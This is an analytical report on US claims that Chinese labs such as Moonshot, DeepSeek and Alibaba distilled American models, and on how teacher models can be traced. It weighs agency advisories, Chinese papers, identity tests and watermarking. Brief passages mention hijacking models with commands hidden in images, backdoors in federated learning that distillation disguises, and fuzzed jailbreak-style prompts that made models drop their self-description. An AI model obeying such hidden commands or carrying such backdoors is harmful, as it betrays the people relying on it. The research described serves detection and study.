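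A lab could also use Fable during RL to grade the student's attempts. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that RL was making distillation more important, and suggested that Chinese labs were using the strongest American models in this way. Lambert and Brand disagree in *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded the week after K3's announcement. A large RL run involves tens of millions of attempts, and sending them all to Fable would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. Lambert recalls a figure of 20 to 40 million for one American developer's final run. If K3 needed that many, grading each attempt once within 18 days would have taken 1.1 to 2.2 million requests a day. The largest campaign Anthropic has alleged, Alibaba's, averaged 640,000 a day. Moonshot could have graded a sample instead, but that would have reduced Fable's influence on the result.

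#### What late training could still have used

The timing does not completely rule out Fable. Lambert says Chinese labs have usually released a model within hours or days, or perhaps a week, of finishing its RL, so Moonshot may still have been training K3 in early July. It could also have started collecting data quickly, since MiniMax allegedly switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

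A small amount of Fable data would have been most useful in a field where American models were far ahead. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems. A lab can have the stronger model answer a set of such problems, then train its own model on the answers to give it a start in the field. Lambert and Brand think this can gain a lab a few months in one domain. If Moonshot trained separate specialist models and combined them at the end, it could have improved one of them in July without repeating the rest of K3's post-training. Nobody has published evidence that it did so.

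Older Claude models are much more plausible sources of training data. Moonshot had many months to collect answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and the three agencies later included both models in its entry. Lambert, who doubts the Fable story, still thinks Chinese labs use strong models such as Opus for some of their SFT data. So Moonshot may well have trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, even if Kratsios named the wrong Claude model or exaggerated what it contributed.

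The agencies repeated the accusation in September in stronger terms, alleging that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. By then Moonshot had had about seven more weeks to collect it. Data gathered after 16 July could not have helped the K3 that surprised developers that month, though it could have gone into an update or a successor. Lambert accepts that Fable could help future models.

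#### Moonshot's reply

Moonshot gave its main answer the day before Kratsios posted, because rumours that K3 was a distilled model were already circulating. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 copied existing models by distillation and credited a new architecture. Huang described an optimiser, which adjusts a model's parameters during training, that gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as older methods get from 40 trillion. Huang also described two changes to how the model passes information between words and between its layers.

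These techniques may explain why K3 was cheap to train for its size. But they mostly concern pre-training and running costs, and a model with an original architecture can still be post-trained on Claude's answers. Huang's denial is less useful because Moonshot has not said where its post-training data came from.

A better point in Moonshot's favour came from Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at its competitor OpenAI. He attacked Moonshot's decision to release K3's weights but conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance, according to 李. OpenAI had been accusing Chinese labs of distillation for 18 months, so Ball had no obvious reason to be generous. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers also objected to the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

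### The joint advisory of 8 September

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is the US government's most detailed public account. It covers six companies and lists the American models the agencies believe each one distilled. The table summarises the entries. The details for Z.ai come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

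| Company | When, according to the agencies | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 listed, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Train R1 and V3; reasoning, legal work, writing, agentic functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed, from the same four companies | Train Kimi K2 and K3; software engineering, mathematics |
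| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improve Qwen; software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude models and Gemini models up to 3 Pro | Improve M2; reasoning traces, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models up to Opus 4.5, GPT-5 models up to 5.2 | Improve Step 4; coding, agentic functions |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

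Some of this repeats what Anthropic had already published, but some seems to come from other sources. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba covered April to June 2026, while the agencies describe distillation by Alibaba in late 2025. No American company can see the traffic to all four providers, so the agencies must have combined several companies' reports or had a source on the Chinese side.

The agencies' description of methods is the best reason to think they know things outsiders do not, because it points towards a Chinese source. They say that Chinese companies built central systems to route requests across many American models, automatically strip out identifying metadata and choose the cheapest path for each request. They also say that StepFun pooled employee accounts and spread its sessions across them. Anthropic or OpenAI might guess at such arrangements from its own logs, but someone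 who had seen the Chinese companies' systems could describe them far more easily.

#### Teachers that did not exist yet

In the DeepSeek entry, the agencies write that the company distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but several of those models came out after mid-2025. The timeline below compares the release dates of the main teacher models on the list with those of DeepSeek's own models.

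| Period | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (26 December 2024), R1 (20 January 2025) |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated V3 (March), updated R1 (28 May) |
| July and August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 (August) |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) | V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp (29 September) |
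| December 2025 | None | V3.2 |

Later versions of V3 can explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 for the V3.2 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final V3.2 in December. But this explanation requires extending the agencies' period by several months, because the end of September is well past mid-2025. It also doesn't work for R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025, before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come out.

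The original R1 could have learned from only a few of the models on the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, as was GPT-4o mini, if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini", a name OpenAI never used. None of these is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, which people suspected DeepSeek of copying, is not on the list. If the agencies have evidence that R1 learned its reasoning from o1, they did not include it in this entry, where it would be most relevant.

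The MiniMax entry has a smaller version of the same fault. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. In this case, the discrepancy would be enough explained if the agencies meant M2.1, which MiniMax released in December.

Moonshot's list is odd in other ways. It counts Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image separately, although these are two names for the same image generator. It includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would have been a poor model to distill from in 2025. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an OpenAI account. One possible explanation is that the agencies obtained a list of the models that Moonshot's routing system could reach. Such a list would be good evidence that Moonshot had access to these models, but it would not show which models' answers were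 used for training.

These errors seem to come from someone merging material from different periods without checking it against release dates. They don't make the whole advisory false, but readers have to take most of it on trust, and the dates are among the few details they can check.

#### The "critical core" of Chinese AI

The agencies base their strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say distillation makes the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper, but do not estimate by how much.

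The reported scale is weak support for this, and the figures are vague. The agencies refer to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. That could mean hundreds of billions, enough to matter a great deal in post-training, or fewer than the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Either amount would be small beside the trillions of tokens that a lab uses in pre-training. Sophisticated routing is no stronger as evidence, because a company that Anthropic bars from its service needs elaborate ways to reach Claude even if it only wants help with debugging.

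Lambert and Brand argue against the claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models are good. If it were, other developers could catch up with K3 or Z.ai's GLM by distilling those models, which are open or due to become open. But American companies that have tried to build competitive open models have found it very hard.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's best-known figure, the roughly $5.6 million it reported spending to train V3. They call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, and DeepSeek's own report explained that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But adding the price of distilled data would hardly change it. At the end of 2024, OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so a billion tokens cost about $10,000 and ten billion about $100,000. The agencies' point makes more sense if the "true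 cost" means what OpenAI spent to create GPT-4o, which DeepSeek did not have to pay.

The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction. Some press coverage has gone further. CyberScoop, for example, summarised the advisory as indicating that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, although the agencies were describing the companies' strategies.

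Intelligence agencies often have good reason to withhold evidence, since publishing an intercepted message tells the target which channel to close. The lack of published proof is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. But without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a conclusion is based on a DeepSeek training record or on Anthropic's blog post. The agencies also had a policy to support. They cite the April memorandum, and they urge American companies to share intelligence and to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Companies are more likely to accept the drawbacks of such measures if they believe distillation is the core of Chinese AI rather than a useful shortcut. This is a reason to trust the agencies' account of distillation's methods more than their account of its consequences.

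### Beijing's replies

China's foreign ministry called the April memorandum's claims "slander", according to 4o4-ai's summary of an Ars Technica report. The government gave a fuller answer on 27 July, after the accusation against Moonshot, when American officials were talking about investigations and sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that Washington had no evidence and no legal basis. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

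In an argument similar to Lambert's, the ministry said Washington was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. This is a good point about K3 and Fable 5, but it does not apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

The double-standard argument has two weaknesses. The ministry named no American company and gave no evidence, which is what it accuses Washington of doing. And even if the charge is true, it matters whether a model's developer permits distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others, including American developers, to distil it, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

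The ministry replied to the joint advisory on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026) reported its statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. The ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States. He or she said the advisory was groundless and reflected American anxiety, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory contained no evidence. They also cite figures showing that Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but a model's popularity there has no bearing on how it was trained.

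In July the ministry mainly denied that Chinese companies relied on distillation. In September it still called the allegations groundless, but put more emphasis on arguing that distillation is normal. The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to fraudulent accounts, disguised traffic and broken terms of use. Neither ministry statement, as published or reported, addresses these objections directly.

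Even a promise from Beijing to act against intellectual property theft might change little, because distillation is not illegal and the clearest wrong in most of these cases is a breach of contract. Unless the two governments first agreed on what counts as theft, Beijing could keep its promise and still let the companies keep distilling.

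## What Chinese papers and the models' own answers reveal

Outsiders can examine two kinds of evidence without access to company logs or intelligence sources. Chinese researchers have published papers about training models on American models' answers, and anyone can question a Chinese model for signs of what it was trained on.

### The Reuters review

On 17 November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It concluded, in the version carried by AsiaOne, that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer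 told Reuters that a team short of computing power can pay for an expensive answer once and keep using it. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

Published papers are good evidence that distillation from American models happens, because the researchers name the teacher model and have little reason to invent one. They are less informative about the labs that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have strong reasons not to disclose their training data. The teacher models in Reuters' examples are also old. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, to write plans for coordinating several coding agents so that a smaller model could learn to do the same.

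### The o1 experiment in Shanghai

Reuters' most detailed example is *O1 Replication Journey*, a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong by Huang, Zou and colleagues. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 English and Chinese examples. The paper describes this as a side experiment to its main one, which concerned mathematics.

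For that, they gathered olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o mini rewrite existing solutions in a longer, step-by-step form. They first trained a mathematical version of Qwen on the rewritten solutions to teach it the format, and then on long solutions distilled from OpenAI's model. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, while o1-preview solved 12. On MATH500, an easier set, it scored 87.2% and o1-preview scored 85.5%.

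Huang and colleagues describe this as surpassing o1-preview, but one extra problem in 30 could easily be luck. The teacher also seems to have been o1-mini, which solved 21. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, Huang's team prompted o1-mini to expand the summaries it shows in place of its hidden reasoning, and the student did not beat its teacher. The basic idea had been in the open literature for more than a year when Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing something similar with Claude. Huang and colleagues give no score for the Qwen model before this training, so readers cannot tell how many of the 13 problems it solved because it was trained on OpenAI's output.

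The side experiment had mixed results. The student learned to work through questions more deliberately but gained no new knowledge. Three experts rated its answers to two sets of 50 general questions, and its average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. Its accuracy on a test of facts in Chinese fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, largely because longer reasoning gave it more chances to make things up. It sometimes wrote as if it were using a search engine and made up the results. Its average safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%.

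Huang and colleagues meant the paper as a criticism of the practice. They wrote that distillation from o1 was widespread but often undisclosed, and warned of a "dependency cycle". They argued that a student model cannot get far past its teacher, and that a lab that relies on a teacher model never learns to build the underlying methods. They worried most about young researchers who would become good at prompting but never learn to solve hard problems from first principles. If they are right, some of the harm from reliance would not appear in any benchmark score. Not every lab had this problem, though. Two months later, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through RL alone.

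### Alibaba's small models

The Alibaba paper in Reuters' review, *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as teachers for text in languages other than Chinese. Alibaba also makes frontier-scale models, and its own Qwen-max was the teacher for Chinese text. The teachers wrote variations on existing questions, answered them, rewrote the answers to hard questions in step-by-step form, checked the facts and selected the most useful examples. After training on these examples, the student models learned to match the output probabilities of larger Qwen models. Alibaba has access to those probabilities because it owns the models.

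AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. Training on the teachers' examples raised the score of a student with 1.5 billion parameters from 6.7 to 13.3, and that of one with 7 billion from 31.4 to 34.8. Training the students to match the larger Qwen models added less than half a point. OpenAI's share of the gain is unclear because the examples came from both GPT and Qwen-max. The judge is a GPT-4 model, so it may score students of GPT-4 too highly.

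These were small, cheap models, useful for jobs such as completing database queries. The paper does not discuss the training of Alibaba's flagship model. But Wang and colleagues also published their processed training data, so any developer can now train on GPT-4's output without contacting OpenAI. *EasyDistill* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit the same group later released for generating such data and training on it. The toolkit is an example of the automation that Reuters reported. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

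### The Jamestown Foundation's review

In July 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of several dozen Chinese papers with an emphasis on military uses. It reports that Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police trained a model on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Members of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well. Researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a text classifier and suggested using it to monitor social media.

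All of these student models do narrow jobs, and two of the three teacher models were already far behind the frontier by 2024. Cheung argues that military journals take a year or two to publish, so the papers show only the minimum that China can do. The delay explains why the teachers are old, but it isn't evidence of what the same researchers did next. Reuters went through Jamestown's material as part of an earlier review. It independently verified the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* puts the total at more than 80 papers and patents.

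Jamestown's notes need more care than its general finding. Judging by the titles, the review has mixed up three of its citations:

| Claim | Subject of the paper cited for it | Subject of the cited paper that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in pictures of tanks and warships hijacked GPT-4o and Claude | Attacks on watermarks in neural networks | Prompt injection in military command systems |
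| PLA-linked researchers removed watermarks but kept the teacher's abilities | Text classification on limited hardware | Attacks on watermarks in neural networks |
| North University of China distilled Claude into a classifier | Prompt injection in military command systems | Text classification on limited hardware |

This looks like an editing slip, and the claims may be correct once the notes are back in order. The claim that Chinese researchers set out to hide where a model came from has a more serious problem. Cheung's example of this as an explicit goal is a University of Science and Technology of China paper about backdoors in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data. In a backdoor attack, one party tampers with its updates so that the shared model misbehaves when it meets a secret trigger. As Cheung's own note explains, the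 researchers used distillation to make the tampered updates look normal. That has nothing to do with copying an American model or hiding its influence. Without this example, the argument about concealment depends mainly on the paper about watermarks.

Cheung also gives two different answers on reliance, calling distillation "essential to the rise" of Chinese AI models in the opening summary but its role "not decisive" in the conclusion. The papers fit the conclusion better, since hardly any of them are about training a leading model.

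### Models that give the wrong name

Cheung's evidence about leading models comes from a test of the models themselves. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and several other institutions, scored models in two ways.

The identity score measures how often a model gets its origin wrong. Lee and colleagues started with 50 questions in several languages about a model's developer, partners, technology and location. They placed the questions inside text designed to make a model drop its usual description of itself. A program repeatedly varied this text and reused the versions that worked. GPT-4o mini then compared each answer with a short statement of the model's real identity. The strict score is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model or another company's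 product.

The resemblance score measures how similar a model's answers are to GPT-4o's in content, logic and style. Another model rates the similarity from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The questions come from three public collections covering general reasoning, mathematics and ordinary chatbot requests.

| Model | Developer | Strict identity score | Resemblance to GPT-4o | Resemblance on mathematics only |
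|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 0.25 | 4.17 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 0.25 | 4.10 | 4.13 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | One of the three highest | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Below the top three | 4.05 | 4.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Almost zero | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Doubao-Pro | ByteDance | Almost zero | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 0.08 | 3.63 | 3.73 |

On both measures, the three Chinese models at the top of the table appear to have been trained on American models' answers. But the team's varied GPTFuzz prompts may have caused some of the wrong names. When Lee and colleagues excluded questions that contained identity-related keywords, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. They acknowledge that some prompts were leading or involved role-play. They also found that Llama, Gemini and GPT all invented a developer for "PersonGPT", a product that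 does not exist. People who rechecked samples agreed with at least 96% of the strict positives for the three models, but this confirms only that the models gave a wrong name, not why they did.

A low identity score is weak evidence of independence, because a developer can easily avoid a high one. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet its answers mostly named Microsoft as the developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. Microsoft had apparently been careful with the training examples about identity.

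The resemblance score is also an unreliable sign that one model was trained on another's answers. This is clearest in mathematics, where Claude, Doubao, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 all resemble GPT-4o to almost the same degree, probably because good solutions to the same problem tend to look alike. Lee and colleagues also compared R1 with several small models that DeepSeek had openly trained on R1's answers. These models scored between 3.2 and 3.8, so they resembled R1 less than Claude resembled GPT-4o. When o1-preview was the reference, R1 scored 4.68, higher than the 4.50 scored by OpenAI's own finished o1.

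Some outside evidence supports Doubao's low scores. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. Careful editing could explain why Doubao knows its own name, but it would less easily explain why its answers to general questions differ from GPT-4o's.

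### Why a model might say it is Claude

Moonshot's Kimi K3 raised the same question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and has significant linguistic similarities with Claude Fable, and treats both as indicators of distillation. A model can learn to use another model's name in at least three ways, which leave somewhat different traces.

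A model can learn the name from chatbot text on the web. If so, the base model, fresh from pre-training, should make the mistake more often than the finished assistant, and American models should make it too. Lee and colleagues found both. Base versions of Qwen2.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.21, while the finished versions scored almost zero. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.29, higher than Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers by OpenAI's models, which fits this explanation. The explanation is more plausible now because the web contains much more text by and about Claude than it did in 2024.

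A model can also pick up the name Claude from another developer's data or model. Wang and colleagues' public dataset is one possible source, and Chinese labs distil from each other. If an open-weight model learned from Claude, a student that learned from that model could call itself Claude even though its developer had never sent Anthropic a request. This is very difficult to distinguish from direct distillation by testing the finished model, because both can produce the same words.

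Direct distillation is the best explanation when a finished model reproduces the habits of one particular closed model. Qwen-Max comes closest to that. Nearly a third of its strict errors involved Claude, while those of the open-weight Qwen models mostly involved GPT. Under pressure, it would decline to play a role and then introduce itself as Claude, in wording very similar to Claude's own. The Qwen models probably all learned from much of the same web text, so the difference suggests that Alibaba added Claude's answers during post-training, though it could have obtained them from someone else. The version that Lee and colleagues tested dates from September 2024, more than a year before the late-2025 campaign described in the US agencies' advisory and well before the traffic that Anthropic reported. If Qwen-Max did learn these habits from Claude's answers, Alibaba was using them much earlier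 than its accusers have alleged.

Lambert doubts that distillation explains much of Chinese labs' performance, but he accepts it as the reason their models identify themselves as Claude. A model tends to repeat phrases that recur in its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. Lambert thinks labs worked around the API's intended behaviour to extract Claude's reasoning, and that training on answers without the reasoning would probably not have produced the effect. He also warns against assuming that the strongest model was the teacher, because developers of open training data have struggled to use the best models as teachers and have often found that a smaller, unexpected one works better. K3's use of Claude's name therefore suggests that it was trained on text from Claude, but is poor evidence that the text came from Fable.

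### Tests that identify a teacher

Researchers have tried to identify the teacher model used to train a student model without asking the student. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping word sequences could not reliably pick the teacher from a list of candidates. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better, because student models reproduce their teachers' sentence structure.

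*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how probable each sentence of a student model's reasoning is under the student, its suspected teacher and the model the student started from. If the suspected teacher is the wrong one, a smaller share of the sentences seems to come from it. The method identifies the right teacher only "to some extent", and several teachers complicate it because each may influence different subjects. This is a serious limitation here because the US agencies say DeepSeek and Moonshot each distilled more than ten American models.

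*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports the best published result. Its method picked the correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven student models tested. With only seven tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about a third, and because the teacher was R1 every time, the result doesn't show how well the method identifies other teachers. A larger problem is that the method needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers hid R1's traces and kept only the final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, which is worse than guessing. American companies mostly hide their models' traces from outsiders. OpenAI or Anthropic could run the test with its own records, but independent researchers would have trouble checking the result.

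### Watermarks and Bessent's claim

A company can make its model's text easier to trace by adding a statistical watermark. At each step, a language model chooses among several plausible next tokens. In one simple scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, and only someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text would contain about 5,000 of them in every 10,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,500 is ten standard deviations above that, which practically never happens by chance.

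A student trained on such text also learns the preference, and researchers call a watermark passed on in this way "radioactive". *TextSeal* (2026) tested this with three schemes, including Google's SynthID. A teacher wrote 5,000 reasoning traces under each scheme, and all three watermarks appeared far above the detection threshold in students trained on the traces that passed a quality check. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports that earlier research put the probability of such a result arising by chance below 10⁻³⁰, even with a closed teacher and test questions that were not in the training data. A developer that knows about a watermark can take steps to weaken it.

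The *TextSeal* test requires the student's parameters, which are public for open-weight models such as Kimi and many of the Qwen models. *Watermark Basins* (2026) studies detection from a model's answers alone, which would also cover closed models. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a watermark passed to students that had seen only the teacher's scores, not its text. It remained detectable after further training, although deliberate removal weakened it. If Claude's scores carried such a watermark, Anthropic might be able to tell whether DeepSeek had trained on them, which the request logs cannot show.

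The US government has claimed to have similar evidence. On 21 July 2026, the day before the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. MeriTalk reports that he threatened sanctions and promised to look into the matter in the coming days or weeks.

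A positive watermark test would be much better evidence than a model that calls itself by the wrong name, because ordinary web text and hallucination do not produce a bias that matches a secret key. Watermarked answers posted on the web could produce one if enough of them got into the training data. But Bessent did not say in these remarks which models he meant, whose watermarks they carried or how strong the results were. He may have been using "watermarks" loosely for things like K3 calling itself Claude. Cheung treats Lee and colleagues' identity test as support for the watermark claim, but that test did not look for watermarks.

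A real watermark is possible. Google has used its SynthID watermark in Gemini, which the US agencies list among the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled. Anthropic published an explanation of Claude's text watermark in August 2026, a month after Bessent spoke. A watermark can expose only models trained on text generated after the company switched it on, so its value as evidence about K3 depends on that date.

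### Strong traces and small gains

Even a conclusive watermark test would not measure how much a student model had gained from its teacher. If the student picks tokens from the marked half of the vocabulary 51% of the time, its rate over 10,000 tokens is two standard deviations above chance, which could be an accident. Over a million tokens, the same rate is twenty standard deviations above chance. The evidence is now overwhelming because the tester collected more text, although the student has learned no more from its teacher. In the *TextSeal* experiments, students of watermarked and unwatermarked teachers improved by similar amounts, so the watermark trace in a student and the student's gain can vary independently.

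A model's use of another model's name is also a poor measure of how much it learned from that model. Phi-4 suggests that a few careful examples can remove the name even when the model learned a great deal from its teacher, and web text can introduce the name when it learned very little. Lambert expects the visible traces of distillation to become an even weaker guide to its benefit. SFT leaves the most obvious traces, but it now provides a smaller share of a model's improvement after pre-training than it used to, while RL provides a larger share.

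## How much a model gains from being trained on another model's answers

To measure how much a student gains from its teacher, researchers have to train the same student in different ways, for example with two different teachers or with none, and compare the results. DeepSeek, several universities and developers of fully open models have published such experiments. Most of the experiments use students far smaller than the models Chinese labs compete with, and the student's size strongly affects the results.

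### What a student can learn through an API

In classic distillation the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, and training minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{classic}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v \mid c_t)\,\log p(v \mid c_t)$$

In this formula, *t* is a position in the text, *c*ₜ is the context (the question and everything written before that position), and *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The teacher gives token *v* probability *q*, and the student gives it probability *p*. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position.

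An API customer receives only the finished text. Training on it minimises a simpler loss:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The new symbol, *y*ₜ, is the token that the teacher wrote at position *t*. Training makes this token more likely but uses no information about what else the teacher might have written. Suppose a teacher continues a proof with "so" 60% of the time, "therefore" 30% and "hence" 10%. Classic distillation teaches the student all three probabilities, whereas a customer who receives "therefore" learns only that it was a possible choice.

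Classic distillation needs *q* for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every position. Some commercial APIs have returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which is not enough. Models from different companies also usually divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities would not match token by token.

If the API picks tokens according to *q*, the text loss averaged over many answers equals the classic loss. Even with this restriction, then, the customer's student is trained toward the same target, but it needs more text to get there. More text cannot make up for what the teacher leaves out, however, and American companies mostly withhold the reasoning.

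An experiment at the Allen Institute for AI suggests how much a student model loses when its teacher's reasoning is hidden. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 4,200 records of another model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, working on software. The student then solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public code. When the researchers deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept only its commands, the student solved 23.0%. The lower figure seems to come from a single run, but repeated runs in the study usually differed by only one or two percentage points. If the same is true of Claude's records, hiding its reasoning removes much of their value for training, and a lab has good reason to try to extract that reasoning.

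### The students of R1

DeepSeek ran the cleanest public experiment, using its own models as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on 804,745 examples. These averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, and three quarters concerned mathematics or code. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text, with no reinforcement learning (RL), so the students learned through the same loss that an API customer would use to train on another model's answers.

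| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
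| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse on science and programming. A tiny model can learn to work carefully through a problem, but it mostly can't take on knowledge of chemistry because it has less room to store it. The student's starting point also matters, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly worse on AIME than a Qwen model less than half its size.

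DeepSeek then tested whether the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could do as well with RL alone. After more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts at each step, the model scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled version. Guo and colleagues conclude that small models trained only with RL need enormous computing power and may still fall short of what distillation achieves.

This is the best evidence that distillation is powerful, but it concerns a fairly small model. DeepSeek's development records allow a rough comparison at a more relevant size. R1-Zero is the 671-billion-parameter V3-Base trained by RL alone. While developing R1, DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3-Base on the same set of about 800,000 examples that the small student models received, and tested the result before any more RL.

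| Benchmark | Qwen 32B, RL alone | Qwen 32B, examples | V3-Base, RL alone | V3-Base, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

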